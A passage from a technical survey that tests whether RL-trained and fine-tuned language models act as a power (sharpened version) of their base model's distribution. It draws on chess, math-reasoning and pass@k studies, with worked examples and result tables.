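6. Run two controls through the same code. Comparing the base model with its own second set of scores should give a slope near 1. Multiplying the base scores by 1.5 and adding noise of the measured size should give a slope near 1.5 and show the highest R² and G that the data allow.
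7. Calculate confidence intervals by resampling whole prompts, since responses to the same prompt aren't independent evidence about how α varies.

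## Testing tokens, whole responses or final answers

A tuned model can be a power of its base model at the level of next tokens, whole responses or final answers, and a model that fits this relation exactly at one level will usually violate it at the other two. The token-level claim is that in every context the tuned model's next-token probabilities are the base model's raised to the power α and rescaled. The response-level claim, which is the one used so far, applies the same relation to the probabilities of whole responses. The answer-level claim applies it to the total probability of each final answer, summed over every response that reaches it.

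### The lookahead factor

Suppose a tuned model is an exact power of its base at the response level. To find its next-token probabilities, let c be the prompt plus the text so far, v a possible next token, and z a continuation from v to the end of the response. The base probability of the response is p(c) p(v | c) p(z | c, v). If we raise this to the power α and sum over all continuations, the factor for c cancels, leaving

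q(v | c) = p(v | c)^α ζ(v) / Σ p(v′ | c)^α ζ(v′), where ζ(v) = Σ p(z | c, v)^α.

The lookahead factor ζ(v) accounts for everything that could follow the token. Without it, this would be ordinary sampling at a temperature of 1/α. Ji, Tutunov and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Power Sampling*, prove this decomposition and note that the two distributions are the same at the last token, because nothing follows it.

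For α above 1, ζ is 1 if the continuation is certain and shrinks as the possibilities spread out. With N equally likely continuations, ζ = N^(1−α), so at α = 2 it is 0.1 for a token with ten continuations and 0.001 for a token with a thousand. Tomihari and Sato give the general rule, log ζ = −(α − 1)H, where H is the Rényi entropy of order α, a measure of spread that equals log N when the N continuations are equally likely. The effect can be very large in long text. If the entropies of two tokens' continuations differ by 5 nats, α = 4 changes the odds between the tokens by a factor of e¹⁵, or about 3 million, compared with low-temperature sampling.

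The end-of-text token always has a lookahead factor of 1, the highest possible value, so an exact power can collapse into short responses even when low-temperature sampling from the same model does not.

### A two-token example

Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues illustrate the difference with two-token responses. The first token is *a* with probability 0.6 and *b* with probability 0.4. After *a*, the second token is *a* with probability 0.9. After *b*, both tokens are equally likely. The table compares squaring the probability of each whole response with squaring and renormalizing the probabilities at each token, which is the same as sampling at temperature 1/2.

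| Response | Base | Response-level power, α = 2 | Temperature 1/2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| aa | 0.54 | 0.777 | 0.684 |
| ab | 0.06 | 0.010 | 0.008 |
| ba | 0.20 | 0.107 | 0.154 |
| bb | 0.20 | 0.107 | 0.154 |

The exponent between any two outcomes is the logarithm of their tuned odds divided by the logarithm of their base odds. Under the response-level power, the lookahead factors for the first token are 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82 for a and 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.5 for b. The tuned odds of a against b are therefore (0.6² × 0.82)/(0.4² × 0.5) = 3.69. The base odds are 1.5, so the exponent is 3.22. For the second token after a, the odds rise from 9 to 81, so the exponent is 2. After b, the two tokens are equally likely in both models, so the exponent can't be estimated.

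In general, the token-level exponent between v and w is

α + [log ζ(v) − log ζ(w)] / [log p(v | c) − log p(w | c)].

The token-level exponent exceeds α when the likelier token leads to more predictable text than the other token does, and falls below α when the likelier token leads to less predictable text. It can be negative. Squaring whole responses gives a token-level exponent of −3.7 in the earlier example, where the likelier token had ten possible endings and the other had one.

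The temperature column has the opposite pattern. Every token-level exponent that can be estimated is 2, but the response-level exponent is 1.50 between aa and ba, 2.41 between ab and ba, and 2 between aa and ab. No single exponent fits, so a model at temperature 1/2 is not a power of its base at the response level. This is easy to miss in an ordinary regression over the four responses, which gives a slope of 2.02 and an R-squared of 0.98.

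### Finding the level with a constant exponent

We can distinguish the two kinds of sharpening by checking whether the exponent is constant across whole responses or across tokens. If the tuned model is a response-level power, all pairs of whole responses to a prompt will give the same exponent, while token-level exponents will vary with position and text. If training acted like a lower temperature, the token-level exponents will be constant and the response-level ones will vary. If the exponents vary at both levels, neither kind of power fits.

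Pairs of responses that diverge early are the most informative. Pairs that differ only in their last token, like aa and ab, give the same exponent under either hypothesis.

For a model at temperature 1/α, the logarithm of a response's probability is

log q(y) = α log p(y) − Σ log S, where S = Σ p(v | c)^α at each position.

The quantity −log S is zero where the base model is certain of the next token and positive elsewhere. A low temperature therefore gives more probability than a response-level power does to responses that pass through uncertain positions. The sum of −log S over a response is easy to compute from the base model's next-token distributions, using the α fitted at the token level, and can be added to the response-level regression as a second variable. Its coefficient should be 1 if training acted like a temperature and 0 if it produced a response-level power. The test needs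 many responses per prompt because the two variables will be strongly correlated in long text, where responses that pass through many uncertain positions also tend to have low likelihoods.

The lookahead factor is harder to check directly. Ji and colleagues estimate it by sampling continuations from the base model and averaging their probabilities raised to the power α − 1. But this average has the same weakness as the sampled estimate of the normaliser, since *A Critical Look at Power Sampling when Test Time Sharpening LLMs* reports that its terms can differ by hundreds of nats. The estimate is more practical near the end of a response or when only a few continuations are plausible.

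One experiment suggests that sharpening a model's distribution over whole responses can help where sharpening its token distributions doesn't. Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues started from deepseek-math-7b-rl, which had already been trained with reinforcement learning on mathematics. Lowering its temperature from 1 to 1/4 left its MATH500 accuracy at 47.1%. Training it toward the fourth power of its own response distribution raised accuracy to 51.5% at temperature 1, with a 95% confidence interval for the gain of 0.9 to 7.9 percentage points. The training objective also included a term that pulled the model toward the low-temperature distribution, so this wasn't a pure response-level power. The experiment doesn't show which kind of sharpening ordinary reinforcement learning resembles.

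### Adding up the paths to an answer

Many different responses can reach the same final answer. Suppose one response, with probability 0.3, reaches answer X, and seven responses, with probability 0.1 each, reach answer Y. The base model gives X 30% and Y 70%. Squaring the response probabilities gives X a weight of 0.3² = 0.09 and Y a weight of 7 × 0.1² = 0.07, so X now has 56% and Y has 44%. Someone who measured only the answers would calculate an exponent of

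log(0.5625/0.4375) / log(0.3/0.7) = −0.30,

although the true response-level exponent is 2. Wang, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupled Marginal Sharpening for Training-Free Inference-Time Scaling*, describe a similar reversal, in which an answer with three paths of probability 0.2 loses to an answer with one path of 0.4.

The calculation is the same as for the first token, except that we group responses by their final answer. Under a response-level power, an answer's weight is its base probability raised to α, times the sum of p(response | answer)^α over the responses that reach it. This sum is 1 for X and 7 × (1/7)² = 1/7 for Y. An answer loses weight when its probability is spread over many responses, just as a token does when many continuations could follow it.

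The error can also go the other way. Suppose training squares the answer probabilities, so that X has 0.09/0.58 = 16% and Y has 84%, and divides Y's share equally among its seven paths as before. The X response now has probability 0.155 and each Y response has 0.121. X's path was three times as likely as each of Y's before training and is now 1.29 times as likely. The response-level exponent is therefore 0.23, which indicates strong flattening, even though the answer-level exponent of 2 indicates strong sharpening.

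As with responses, testing whether the exponent is constant requires at least three answers to the same question.

At very high exponents, answer-level and response-level powers can select different answers. *Self-Consistency via Marginal Sharpening* (Arzhantsev, Sakhi and Chopin, 2026) shows that an answer-level power converges on the answer with the most total probability, which is Y in the example. Majority voting, which samples many responses and returns the most common answer, estimates that same answer. A response-level power instead converges on the single most likely response, whose answer in the example is X.

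Yang, Sun and Ma (2026) found in *More Correct Mass, Worse Answers* that this conflict can reduce accuracy in practice. They compared majority voting over eight ordinary responses with voting that targeted the fourth power of the response distribution. The power version was less accurate in seven of nine combinations of model and benchmark, by up to 18.5 percentage points. In one representative setting, the total probability of correct responses tended to rise while the correct answer's lead over its strongest competitor tended to shrink. Some of the loss could come from approximating the target with a small sample.

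If the reward depends only on the final answer, a reward tilt multiplies the probability of every response that reaches a given answer by the same factor, so the answer's total probability changes by that factor too. The optimum for a correctness reward therefore has the same gap between correct and wrong outcomes for whole responses as for final answers, and it preserves the probability ratios among wrong outcomes at both levels. Finding a slope of 1 and the same constant gap at both levels favours a tilt over a response-level power.

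### Which level common measurements use

| Measurement | Level |
|---|---|
| Next-token slopes, counts of changed top tokens, average token entropy | Token |
| Total log-probabilities of complete responses, and their rank correlations | Response |
| Perplexity | Response, but divided by length |
| Answer frequencies, answer entropy, majority votes | Answer |
| Accuracy and pass@k | Answer, with all correct answers grouped together |
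| Probabilities of multiple-choice letters, without reasoning | All three, if the response is a single letter |

*Sparse but Critical* evaluates both models on text written by the reinforcement-learning model, so its token-level results describe positions this model reaches. The chess exponents measure final answers, because Shen and colleagues sum each move's probability over sampled reasoning traces.

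A model's average token entropy can be lower on harder problems even when its final answers vary more. *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary* (2025) reports both token and answer entropy for a model trained with GSPO, a relative of GRPO. Average token entropy was 0.087 on AMC 2023 and 0.065 on the harder AIME 2025 problems, while answer entropy was 1.64 on AMC and 4.88 on AIME.

Training can also move answer entropy and token entropy in opposite directions. *Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation* (2025) grouped 256 responses per question by final answer and found that answer entropy fell after RLVR in two small Qwen models, including on questions the base model almost never solved. *The Invisible Leash* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) also found lower answer entropy after RLVR, but average token entropy rose in some models. If responses also got longer in those models, the rise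 would be hard to reconcile with a response-level exponent above 1. The entropy of a whole response is the expected sum of the token entropies along it, so longer responses with more uncertain tokens would generally have a higher total entropy, while an exponent above 1 can only lower it.

No published study appears to compare exponents at these levels for a chat-tuned model and its pretrained base. The calibration results for chat models mostly concern single-letter answers, where the levels coincide, so we can't infer from them what happens in a reply of several paragraphs. Many chat replies also have no clearly defined final answer. Fifty jokes about coffee could be fifty outcomes if we group them by exact wording, ten by punchline, or one by topic, and each grouping could give a different exponent. Arzhantsev and colleagues similarly point out that two programs can implement the same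 algorithm with different variable names or control flow, so matching exact strings splits the support for one solution.

To be interpretable, a study should state the level of its exponent and measure at least one other level on the same prompts:

- **Tokens:** Report which model wrote the contexts, and give exponents separately for early and late positions. Under a response-level power, the lookahead factor should matter less near the end, where fewer continuations remain.
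- **Responses:** Report exponents separately for pairs that diverge early and pairs that diverge late.
- **Answers:** Give the rule for grouping responses, the number sampled per prompt, and the treatment of responses with no recognisable answer. Report how many distinct paths led to each answer, because a difference in spread can change the exponent even when the response-level exponent is fixed.

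## Exponents measured in trained models

Two studies from 2026 measured exponents in trained models, one for final answers in chess and the other for next tokens in mathematics. No published study appears to have fitted an exponent to the probabilities of complete free-text responses.

### The chess experiment

Shen and colleagues trained small language models to play chess, using the same stages as for reasoning models. They pretrained on human games from the website Lichess. For supervised fine-tuning, they took puzzle positions, sampled likely continuations from a pretrained model, wrote these out as a branching search, and added the puzzle's solution. The fine-tuned model therefore reasons in chess moves before choosing one. They then trained it with GRPO, using a reward of 1 if every move in its solution was correct and 0 otherwise. All the exponents come from one 50-million-parameter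 model pretrained on 4.6 billion tokens.

Chess suits this test because a position usually has only a few dozen legal moves, each written with four tokens, so a program can score all of them and compute the normaliser exactly. The probability of a post-trained model's move depends on the reasoning before it, so Shen and colleagues computed the probability of every legal move after each of 128 sampled reasoning traces and averaged the results to estimate each move's overall probability. The pretrained model doesn't reason, so they scored its moves directly.

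The KL fit produced both a single exponent for all positions and a separate exponent for each position. ExplainedSharp is the share of the divergence between the two models that the fitted power removes. The ranges in brackets cover the middle half of positions.

| Change | Shared exponent | Median exponent per position | Overall ExplainedSharp | Median ExplainedSharp per position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
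| Pretraining to SFT | 0.57 | 0.63 (0.44 to 0.88) | −0.01 | 0.09 (−0.01 to 0.26) |
| SFT to RL step 50 | 1.05 | 1.12 (0.91 to 1.41) | 0.03 | 0.16 (0.02 to 0.54) |
| SFT to RL step 100 | 1.15 | 1.25 (0.98 to 1.64) | 0.09 | 0.24 (0.03 to 0.68) |
| SFT to RL step 250 | 1.27 | 1.47 (1.07 to 2.06) | 0.16 | 0.42 (0.07 to 0.84) |
| SFT to RL step 500 | 1.27 | 1.52 (1.03 to 2.39) | 0.14 | 0.39 (0.04 to 0.88) |
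| SFT to RL step 750 | 1.35 | 1.72 (1.14 to 2.81) | 0.17 | 0.49 (0.08 to 0.93) |

The regression on centred log-probabilities gave smaller exponents than the KL fit at every RL step:

| Change | Shared slope | Median slope per position | Overall R² | Median R² per position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining to SFT | 0.60 | 0.62 (0.47 to 0.76) | 0.40 | 0.44 (0.30 to 0.58) |
| SFT to RL step 50 | 0.99 | 1.03 (0.89 to 1.16) | 0.68 | 0.75 (0.62 to 0.85) |
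| SFT to RL step 100 | 1.03 | 1.07 (0.92 to 1.21) | 0.63 | 0.71 (0.57 to 0.81) |
| SFT to RL step 250 | 1.07 | 1.12 (0.94 to 1.29) | 0.60 | 0.68 (0.53 to 0.80) |
| SFT to RL step 500 | 1.06 | 1.12 (0.94 to 1.29) | 0.57 | 0.65 (0.49 to 0.77) |
| SFT to RL step 750 | 1.13 | 1.18 (0.99 to 1.38) | 0.56 | 0.63 (0.48 to 0.76) |

### Sharpening explains a small part of the change

Reinforcement learning sharpened the fine-tuned model on average, with an exponent of 1.35, which turns odds of 3 to 1 between two moves into about 4.4 to 1. But applying that exponent to the fine-tuned model removes only 17% of its divergence from the RL model. This fraction, ExplainedSharp, was already 0.16 at step 250 and barely rose with more training.

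The exponents also vary widely between positions. At step 750, a quarter of positions had an exponent below 1.14 and a quarter above 2.81. This spread is strong evidence against a single exponent for every prompt, although some of it must come from noise in the estimated probabilities.

The shared exponent is lower than the median because training reversed the ranking of the moves in some positions. Suppose that in each of four positions, the fine-tuned model gives one move a probability of 0.7 and the other 0.3. Training raises the first move's probability to 0.9 in three positions and lowers it to 0.2 in the fourth. The exponent is 2.6 in each of the first three positions, but the best shared exponent for all four is 1.14. The chess model had such reversals, since RL sometimes promoted correct moves that the fine-tuned model had given very low probability.

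Fitting each position separately raises the median ExplainedSharp to 0.49. This seems to support the per-prompt form of the hypothesis, but a power may fit best where training changed little. The median would not show this because it counts every position equally, while the overall score gives more weight to positions where training changed more. For example, if a power removes 90% of a divergence of 0.02 at each of two positions and 5% of a divergence of 0.30 at a third, the median score is 0.90 but the overall score is 0.15.

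The other reason is that a separate exponent makes the test easy to pass when only two moves matter. With exactly two moves, any change that keeps their order is a power for some exponent. During RL, the average entropy of the move distribution fell from 1.370 to 0.705 nats, roughly from the entropy of four equally likely moves to that of two. A median of 0.49 is therefore not very impressive.

The fall in entropy also shows what the exponent of 1.35 leaves out. At the best exponent, the fitted power and the tuned model have the same mean base log-likelihood. Substituting this into the KL divergence gives

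KL(q ‖ p_α) = H(p_α) − H(q),

where H is entropy and, for a shared exponent, both sides are averages over positions. The fitted power is therefore always more spread out than the tuned model unless the fit is perfect. When training concentrates probability on a move that the base model ranked low, the entropy falls but the fitted exponent doesn't rise to match.

### Why the regression exponent is smaller

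At step 750 the KL fit gave 1.35 and the regression gave 1.13, partly because the regression gives bad moves as much weight as good ones. Suppose the base model gives two good moves probabilities of 0.6 and 0.3, ten poor moves 0.0099 each, and ten terrible moves 0.0001 each. Training changes the good moves to 0.86 and 0.13 and divides the probability of every other move by ten. The KL fit gives an exponent of about 2.2, because nearly all the probability is on the good moves. The regression gives 1.13, because the ratio between a poor move and a terrible one hasn't changed.

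Imperfect agreement between the models lowers the slope too. A regression slope is the correlation between the two sets of log-probabilities times the ratio of their standard deviations, and here the correlation is the square root of R². At step 50 the correlation was 0.82, and the standard deviation of the RL model's log-probabilities was 1.20 times that of the fine-tuned model's. By step 750 the ratio had risen to 1.51, but the correlation had fallen to 0.75, so the slope reached only 1.13.

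This also explains how R² could fall from 0.68 to 0.56 while the slope rose. As a multiple of the variance in the fine-tuned log-probabilities, the variance explained by the line grew only from 0.98 to 1.28, while the unexplained variance grew from 0.46 to 1.00. So training was adding changes unrelated to the fine-tuned log-probabilities faster than it was scaling them up.

The score G, the share of the squared change in log-probabilities that the fitted slope removes, is less than 0.02 at step 750. Noise makes this figure too low, because it adds to the leftover variance and shrinks the slope. If half the leftover variance were noise and the true slope were 1.35, G would be about 0.20, close to the overall ExplainedSharp.

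Shen and colleagues don't report scoring the fine-tuned model twice with separate sets of 128 traces, which would measure the sampling noise. Without this control, we can't tell how much of the unexplained 32% at step 50 came from sampling. The later decline in R² is better evidence of a real change because the number of traces stayed the same, though noise could have grown somewhat as the RL model made unlikely moves rarer.

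### The fine-tuning stage is even less like a power

The shared KL exponent from pretraining to supervised fine-tuning was 0.57, but flattening the pretrained model with this exponent brought it no closer to the fine-tuned model (ExplainedSharp = −0.01).

The low exponent comes partly from the KL fit, which heavily penalises a distribution that gives almost no probability to moves the tuned model plays. Flattening the distribution reduces that penalty. An exponent of 0.57 turns a weight of 0.001 into about 0.02 before rescaling. If fine-tuning introduces moves to which the pretrained model gave almost no probability, the fit will flatten the whole distribution to raise their probability.

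The regression supports this reading. The correlation between the two models' log-probabilities was 0.63, but the fine-tuned model's were 95% as spread out as the pretrained model's. The slope of 0.60 therefore reflects disagreement about the moves much more than flattening. G is 0.23 for this stage, but that isn't evidence that the fine-tuned model is a power of the pretrained one either. Two unrelated sets of log-probabilities with equal spread would give a slope of 0 and a G of 0.5, so G is hard to interpret when the slope is well below 1.

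Some of this difference comes from reasoning. The pretrained model's probabilities are for an immediate choice, while the fine-tuned model's are averages over 128 lines of thought, which might each favour a different move. If each training stage raised its starting model's distribution to a power, the exponents would multiply to 0.57 × 1.35, or 0.77, and the final model would be a flattened version of the pretrained one. Neither stage fits a power well enough for that product to be reliable, but it shows how much the exponent can depend on which model is used as the base.

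### The chess exponents describe moves, not reasoning

The chess exponents are answer-level, so they don't show whether RL made likely reasoning traces even more likely. The entropies suggest that RL concentrated the model's final choice of move more than its reasoning. The entropy of the move distribution fell by about half, while the average entropy of the reasoning tokens fell only 8%, from 0.536 to 0.492 nats.

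### A model trained toward a power

Low fit scores are easier to interpret if we know what a model trained toward a power would look like. Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues provide part of that comparison. In their method, the model being trained generates 16 candidate solutions to a problem, and a frozen teacher model scores them in blocks of 64 tokens. The update gives more weight to candidates that are more likely under the fourth power of the teacher's distribution. An optional second term, the anchor, pulls each next-token distribution toward the teacher's distribution at temperature 1/4, with its strength set by the coefficient λ.

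The main measurements are estimated next-token slopes between Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, trained with Qwen2.5-Math-7B as the teacher, and its own starting weights. The comparison was ordinary distillation, which keeps the anchor and drops the term for whole responses.

| Training loss | Median slope on the trained model's text | Median slope on the starting model's text | Share of the entropy gap closed |
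|---|---|---|---|
| Whole-response term only | 2.02 (1.71 to 2.36) | 1.21 | 84% |
| With anchor, λ = 0.5 | 1.28 (1.20 to 1.37) | Not reported | 46% |
| With anchor, λ = 1 | 1.24 (1.17 to 1.32) | 1.17 | 33% |
| With anchor, λ = 2 | 1.19 (1.14 to 1.29) | 1.14 | 32% |
| Anchor only (ordinary distillation) | 1.14 (1.11 to 1.18) | 1.11 | 25% |

The last column shows how far training moved the average next-token entropy from the starting model's value toward the target's, measured on text the trained model generated.

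With the whole-response term alone, the slope reached 2.02, about half the target exponent of 4. Ordinary distillation from the same teacher gave a slope of only 1.14, so copying a better teacher can't explain the difference. The estimator can therefore detect training that targets a power of the base distribution, at least in this model.

The slope didn't reach 4 for several reasons. Training was short, with 300 steps of two prompts each. The target was a power of the 7B model, while the slope compares the 1.5B model with an earlier version of itself. Even an exact fourth power of the distribution over whole responses wouldn't have a next-token slope of 4 everywhere, because the lookahead factor raises some slopes and lowers others. The entropy column makes the same run look more successful because a moderate exponent already removes most of the entropy from a distribution in which one option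 is much more likely than the rest.

The target for ordinary distillation was the teacher at a temperature of 1/4, which has a next-token exponent of exactly 4 relative to the teacher in every context, but the measured slope was only 1.14. A low slope after a short training run is therefore little evidence of how sharp the training target was. A low exponent for a model trained with RLVR could likewise mean that training stopped early.

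The slope of 2.02 also appeared only on text that the trained model wrote itself, and it was 1.21 on text from the starting model. Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues attribute this to the training signal, which came only from the student's own answers. Ordinary distillation gave similar slopes on the two kinds of text, 1.11 and 1.14, so measuring on a model's own text doesn't always raise the slope this much. If the trained model were its starting model at a lower temperature, the slope would be the same on both kinds of text. GRPO also learns from the model's own samples, so measuring GRPO's exponent on only one kind of text could miss most of the effect or overstate how far it extends.

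In other runs, the starting model was its own teacher, so the target was a power of the base distribution. But these runs used the 7B and 8B models whose slopes were too noisy to tell training methods apart. The methods did differ in accuracy for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which scored 73.3% on MATH500 after training with the whole-response term alone and 62.3% after ordinary distillation.

The researchers estimated each model's distance to the power distribution from how uneven the sampler's weights were when that model supplied the candidates. Even with the right target, training covered only part of this distance. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the estimated divergence fell 22%, from 0.579 for the untrained model at a temperature of 1/4 to 0.454 after training. Accuracy at that temperature rose from 70.1% to 78.5%. For Qwen3-8B-Base, the divergence fell by 13% to 27%, depending on the number of candidates.

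We still can't tell from this control whether the chess model's ExplainedSharp of 0.17 is low for a model trained toward a power, because the study reports slopes but not how well a line fits, and it measures tokens while the chess study measures moves. For a direct comparison, one could train a chess model toward a power of its fine-tuned checkpoint and apply both chess fits to it.

### Chat-tuned models and larger RLVR models

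No published study appears to have fitted an exponent relating a chat-tuned model to its pretrained base and reported how good the fit is. The early RLHF experiments on gender bias and calibration imply exponents of about 1.7 and 2.5, but neither compared the two models' probabilities answer by answer. Zhang and colleagues derive an exponent for preference training from human ratings and an assumed KL coefficient, not from a trained model.

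Luo and colleagues fit temperatures between chat models and pretrained models on multiple-choice questions, but their tables give the resulting calibration errors instead of the temperatures. In one comparison, they separated the training stages by testing versions of Llama-3.1-8B on MedMCQA, a set of medical exam questions, and measuring the average gap between confidence and accuracy. The gap was 14.9% after supervised fine-tuning, 25.1% after DPO was added, and 25.2% after RLVR was also added. Fitting a temperature reduced these gaps to between 4.6% and 6.0%.

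This pattern would make sense if DPO raised the exponent on the answer letters and RLVR left it almost unchanged. But repairing calibration successfully is poor evidence that a tuned model is a power of its base, because a temperature fitted to an unrelated pretrained model can also work well. The same method reduced GPT-4o's calibration error from 21.2% to between 7.0% and 8.0% using Llama-3-8B, Qwen2.5-7B or Gemma-3-12B, none of which is GPT-4o's base.

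Entropy matching has a similar weakness. *Beyond Distribution Matching* (2026) reports next-token exponents of 1.08 and 1.10 for two supervised fine-tuned models, chosen to match the models' average entropy to that of a third model fine-tuned in a different way. These figures compare alternative fine-tuning methods, not a tuned model with its base. Entropy matching can also produce a large exponent when no power fits. If training changes probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 to 0.10, 0.85 and 0.05, matching the entropy gives an exponent of about 3.6. The KL fit, which accounts for which response gained probability, gives an exponent of about zero.

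There is some evidence that changing the temperature can't reproduce the effect of supervised fine-tuning. *Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models* (2026) compared fine-tuned models with their starting checkpoints at seven temperatures from 0.5 to 5. On ten of twelve models, the starting checkpoint did worse than both fine-tuned versions, even with the best temperature chosen separately for each prompt. The score measured distance from a target distribution, so it doesn't show how close the fine-tuned model was to a power of its starting checkpoint.

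There is also indirect evidence that some tuned models are already sharp. In experiments by Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues, lowering the temperature to 1/4 raised the MATH500 accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B by 19.9 percentage points and that of Qwen3-8B-Base by 13.0. The gain was only 0.6 points for the chat model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and zero for deepseek-math-7b-rl, which had already been trained with reinforcement learning. The Llama result is weaker evidence because the model's default settings already used a temperature of 0.6 and top-p sampling. A model can also be insensitive to temperature because training concentrated its probability on a few responses, whether or not its base model preferred them.

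No directly fitted exponent seems to be available for RLVR models larger than the 50-million-parameter chess model. Researchers chose the exponent of 4 that appears throughout the work on power sampling because it gave good accuracy, and did not estimate it from a trained model.

Existing models could be used to fill the gap in measurements for chat tuning. The Allen Institute for AI has released checkpoints of Tulu 3 8B from after supervised fine-tuning, after DPO and after RLVR. Luo and colleagues tested these three checkpoints. Scoring the same responses under all three and under the pretrained Llama-3.1-8B would give an exponent and a fit score for each stage.

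## Comparing which responses each model can produce

Far more studies have counted the problems that base and tuned models can solve than have fitted an exponent. The usual test is to draw many responses to each problem from both models and check whether any are correct. An exact power of the base model can both lose and gain solutions in this test, so the results are weaker evidence about the power form than they seem. Researchers still often conclude that training only sharpened the base distribution if the tuned model solves almost nothing that the base model couldn't.

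### Effective support and its detection limit

Comparing the two models' exact supports, the sets of responses to which they give nonzero probability, can't distinguish them, because the softmax function that turns a model's token scores into probabilities gives every token a probability above zero. Wu and colleagues prove that training a model on its own samples can't raise a response's probability from zero, but no response starts at zero under a softmax.

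They also argue that a correct response whose probability starts below some small threshold ε will stay negligible. But under their bound, the probability of a response that training never rewards can grow by a factor of up to exp(2ηTK), where T is the response's length in tokens, K is the number of updates and η is the step size for the token scores. With 1,000 tokens, 1,000 updates and a step size of 10⁻⁵, the factor is e²⁰, or about 500 million. The bound rules out so little that only measurement can show whether such responses stay rare.

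Researchers sample from a model to estimate its effective support, defined here as the set of responses with probability above ε. The chance of missing a response of probability p in k independent samples is (1 − p)^k, which falls to 5% when p is about −ln(0.05)/k, or 3/k. If a response doesn't appear in k samples, its probability is therefore below about 3/k, with 95% confidence. This limit is 1.2% for 256 samples and 0.037% for 8,192.

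Almost every individual long response is far below any such limit, so studies use pass@k, which groups all correct responses together. For each problem, they draw n samples, count the c correct ones, and compute

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. This is the chance that a random k of the n samples include a correct one. They then average over problems.

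The measured limit depends on the sampling settings. Wu and colleagues used the same temperature and top-p truncation as Yue and colleagues, so in both studies a solution that needs even one truncated token could never appear, however many samples they drew. Chance can also make identical models appear to differ. If a model's success rate on a problem is exactly 1/k, it will solve the problem at least once in k samples about 63% of the time. Two batches of k samples from that model would then disagree on whether the problem was solved for about 47% of such problems, and half of those disagreements would look like gains and half like losses. Sampling the base model twice would measure this noise.

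### How a power changes pass@k

Suppose a prompt has one response with probability 0.5 and fifty others with probability 0.01 each. Squaring and rescaling these probabilities raises the first to 0.98 and lowers each of the others to 0.0004. The chance that a given rare response appears in 64 samples falls from 47% to 2.5%. The response is still possible, but we would need about 1,640 samples to have a 47% chance of seeing it.

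Suppose two problems have these probabilities, but only the most likely response is correct in one, and only one of the rare responses is correct in the other. Squaring raises the average pass@1 from 26% to 49% but lowers the average pass@64 from 74% to 51%. The powered model has the higher average for up to four samples, and the base model does from five onward. Pass@k curves can therefore cross under an exact power, or under any training that makes a model more reliable on some problems and less reliable on others.

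A pure correctness tilt can't lower pass@k at any k, because it raises the success rate on every problem that the model sometimes gets right and sometimes wrong. It can also raise entropy. If one wrong response has probability 0.9 and ten correct ones have 0.01 each, a strong tilt raises the entropy from 0.56 to nearly 2.3 nats. Wu and colleagues state that such a tilt always lowers entropy and typically lowers pass@k for large k, but neither claim follows.

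A gain at large k doesn't refute the claim that the post-trained model is a power of its base either, because the base model's most likely response can still be rare in samples. Suppose the only correct response has probability 10⁻⁴, and 10¹² wrong responses share the rest equally. A batch of 8,192 samples from the base model would miss the correct response 44% of the time. But it is the most likely single response, so squaring the base distribution and renormalizing raises its probability to 99.99%.

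Mild sharpening has increased coverage in practice. In *A Critical Look at Power Sampling when Test Time Sharpening LLMs*, Talwar and colleagues also measured pass@k on MATH500 for the versions of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct they trained toward powers of its distribution. At large k, an exponent of 1.5 raised pass@k above the starting model's, while higher exponents lowered it. The researchers suggest that mild sharpening brings out solutions the model could already produce but rarely sampled.

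### Crossing curves in RLVR models

Yue and colleagues compared pass@k before and after RLVR on mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The RLVR models did better with one sample, but the base models overtook them, usually within tens or hundreds of samples. On the Minerva benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model scored about nine points higher than its RLVR version at 128 samples.

The table follows one GRPO run that started from Qwen2.5-7B. The training and held-out problems come from Omni-MATH, a set of competition problems.

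| GRPO steps | Training problems: pass@1 | Training problems: pass@256 | Held-out problems: pass@1 | Held-out problems: pass@256 | MATH500: pass@1 | MATH500: pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% | 34.5% | 96.2% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% | 74.4% | 97.2% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% | 75.4% | 96.0% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% | 76.3% | 95.4% |

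On the training problems, pass@1 more than quadrupled while pass@256 fell by 2.9 points. The optimum for a correctness reward would not lose coverage on its training problems, although low-temperature sampling might account for some of the loss. In a separate comparison, adding a small KL penalty left pass@1 about the same but made pass@128 much lower.

Yue and colleagues also listed which problems each model solved. The base model solved 23 of the 30 AIME24 problems, and the RLVR model solved 19 of those 23 and no others. For a range of about 50 programming problems from LiveCodeBench, the starting model was already instruction-tuned, and RLVR added one solved problem and lost four. These lists support the loose claim that RLVR adds little new within the sampling budget. They are consistent with a power of the base distribution, but also with other changes to it.

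Another experiment does provide evidence against a single token-level exponent, though not against a response-level one. Raising the RLVR model's temperature from 0.6 to 0.9 on AMC23 roughly matched its entropy to the base model's at 0.6. If RLVR had applied the same exponent to every next-token distribution, that exponent would be 0.9/0.6, or 1.5, and the two models would produce identical distributions at these temperatures. But the base model still had higher pass@k.

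### Problems kept, gained and lost

Wu and colleagues sorted problems into four groups by which model produced a correct answer: only the base model (shrinkage), only the tuned model (expansion), both (preservation) or neither (out of support). For most models, they drew 4,096 or 8,192 samples per mathematics problem and 1,024 or 2,048 per problem in other subjects. For OLMo-2-1B, they drew 256 per problem and tested only mathematics.

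| Tuned model | Kept | Gained | Lost | Solved by neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProRL-1.5B, version 1 | 2,400 | 36 | 163 | 805 |
| ProRL-1.5B, version 2 | 2,388 | 48 | 175 | 793 |
| AceReason-Nemotron-7B | 2,715 | 28 | 56 | 605 |
| Skywork-OR1-7B | 2,685 | 26 | 86 | 607 |
| AceReason-Nemotron-14B | 2,418 | 8 | 23 | 501 |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus (14B) | 2,474 | 16 | 23 | 437 |
| OLMo-2-1B | 761 | 83 | 104 | 599 |

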